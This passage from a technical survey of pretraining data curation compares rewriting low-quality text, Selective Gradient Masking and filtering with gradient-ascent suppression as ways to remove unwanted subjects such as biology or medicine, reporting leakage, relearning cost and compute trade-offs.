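Su and colleagues rewrote their lowest-scoring text instead of discarding it. They split the pages into short segments and had Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the facts. This turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. The rewriting took about 1.8 × 10²² operations, assuming two operations per parameter for each token read or written. That is more than five times the earlier estimate for scoring a 15-trillion-token crawl with a small classifier.

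Rewriting can save a useful page that has a bad layout or an informal style. But it also makes the corpus depend on another model's judgement about which details are noise and how to phrase the rest. It may add errors, as when the rewritten note about tea placed three steepings in one day. It also removes dialect and personal voice, even if it keeps every fact. The existing classifiers are poor at checking the result because they score Wikipedia-style prose higher than other prose with the same content.

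Ettinger and colleagues tested several of Nemotron-CC's machine-written collections by mixing them into short training runs. Sets of varied questions and answers improved on natural text in some areas. Four other collections, including condensed passages and lists of facts, did worse than natural text, so the team left them out. But the natural text had already been filtered, so these results don't show that training on rewritten versions of bad pages is worse than discarding those pages.

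### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues propose Selective Gradient Masking as an alternative to safety filters. The method keeps the flagged text in training but steers what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters that the developer later deletes.

The method reserves part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. Training computes a gradient for each document, which gives the change to every parameter that would improve the prediction. The method then treats three classes of document differently.

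| Class | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Flagged as the unwanted subject | The whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change |
| Confidently harmless | The reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| Unlabelled | Training proceeds normally, and any parameter can change |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

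The method tolerates a weak classifier because of its unlabelled class. Once flagged documents have trained the reserved parameters on a subject, those parameters also respond to unflagged documents about it and take up much of the learning from them. Gradient measurements support this, since unflagged Spanish text changed the reserved parameters far more than English text did. But the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

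To measure leakage, the team trained models of up to 64 million parameters and left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 20 percent unlabelled, the largest model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 percent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent until 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. A filter's leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models.

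The team also varied both kinds of classifier error. Masking removed Spanish better than filtering did at every recall below 100 percent, most clearly between 40 and 80 percent, but it left the model somewhat worse at English. When the classifier missed 1 percent of the Spanish, the fully trained masked model predicted English about as well as the filtered model had 80 percent of the way through its training. Spanish and English are also easy to tell apart, and the reserved parameters may not capture what a model learns from a dangerous passage in an ordinary biology text as reliably.

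A second experiment used real classifier labels. The team trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. They compared masking against two filters, a narrow one that removed biology articles and a broad one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives the share of training compute effectively lost on each kind of text. A loss of 95 percent means an unfiltered model could predict that text equally well with 5 percent of the compute.

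| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the broad filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge, relative to no filtering, was 5 percent (6 percent elsewhere in the paper). The filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one because the freed compute went to training on more of it. A developer who switched from the narrow filter to masking would therefore lose about 15 points.

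The removal was also hard to undo. Relearning biology to the level of the unfiltered model took 92 million tokens, the same as after broad filtering. Relearning took 13 million tokens after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in an already trained model.

Masking is the only method here that can reverse some wrongful removals without another training run. Before deletion, the model still contains what it learned from the flagged pages, including the harmless ones, so a developer could give that version to vetted users. But the developer can't restore only what the model learned from the harmless pages, because the dangerous ones trained the same parameters. In the standard set-up, the version before deletion is also poor at biology, with an effective compute loss of 85 percent. A looser variant reduced this to 30 percent and still had an 88 percent loss after deletion.

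In both experiments, the team assigned harmless documents to the unlabelled class at random. A real developer would use that class for documents the classifier is unsure about, and these tests don't show how well that works. The models were also too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the team measured only text prediction.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with gradient ascent, which changes a model's parameters to make a text less likely. Glarou and Jaggi ranked FineWeb-Edu documents by medical content and removed the top ones, up to 20 percent of the tokens. They trained the model normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5 percent.

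This made medicine much harder to relearn. A filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters needed about 0.1 million tokens of biomedical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the ratio was only three. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the number used in pretraining, so an attacker could still recover this level of performance with little training.

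With suppression, a classifier error can affect training twice. If the classifier mistakes veterinary pages for human medicine, the model loses those pages and may also be trained against them. If it misses a medical page, the model learns from that page and the suppression steps never target it. Using a stricter cut-off for suppression than for removal limits the first problem, because doubtful pages are removed but not trained against. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge both risks but didn't vary the classifier's accuracy, so it is unknown how much harm these errors do.

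### How the methods compare

The table compares what happens to wrongly removed and wrongly admitted text under each method. For quality filters, wrongly admitted text is junk, and for the last two methods it is text on the unwanted subject.

| Method | Can the developer reverse a wrongful removal? | Tolerance of missed documents | Main extra cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic thresholds with repetition | Only by retraining | Some, if junk scores low and gets little repetition | Topic labels and small trial models | 501 billion parameters (about 23 billion active) |
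| Highest of several scores | Only by retraining | Low, since one classifier can admit junk | Several scoring passes | 8 billion |
| Line-level filtering | Only by retraining | Depends on the line classifier | Judging every line | Small models |
| Tree-based filtering | Only by retraining | Low for junk in good clusters | A strong model scores up to a tenth of the text | 4 billion |
| Random selection by score | Only by retraining, but survivors show what is missing | Same as its classifier | Almost none | 175 billion |
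| Control tokens | Nothing is removed | Low for junk tagged as good | Training on all the text | No result given here |
| Rewriting | Only by retraining on the originals | May clean junk or disguise it | Generating new text | 8 billion |
| Selective Gradient Masking | Partly, by using the model before deletion | High in small tests | 5 to 6 percent of compute | 254 million |
| Filtering with suppression | Only by retraining | Limited and not tested directly | About 2 percent more training steps | 1.03 billion |
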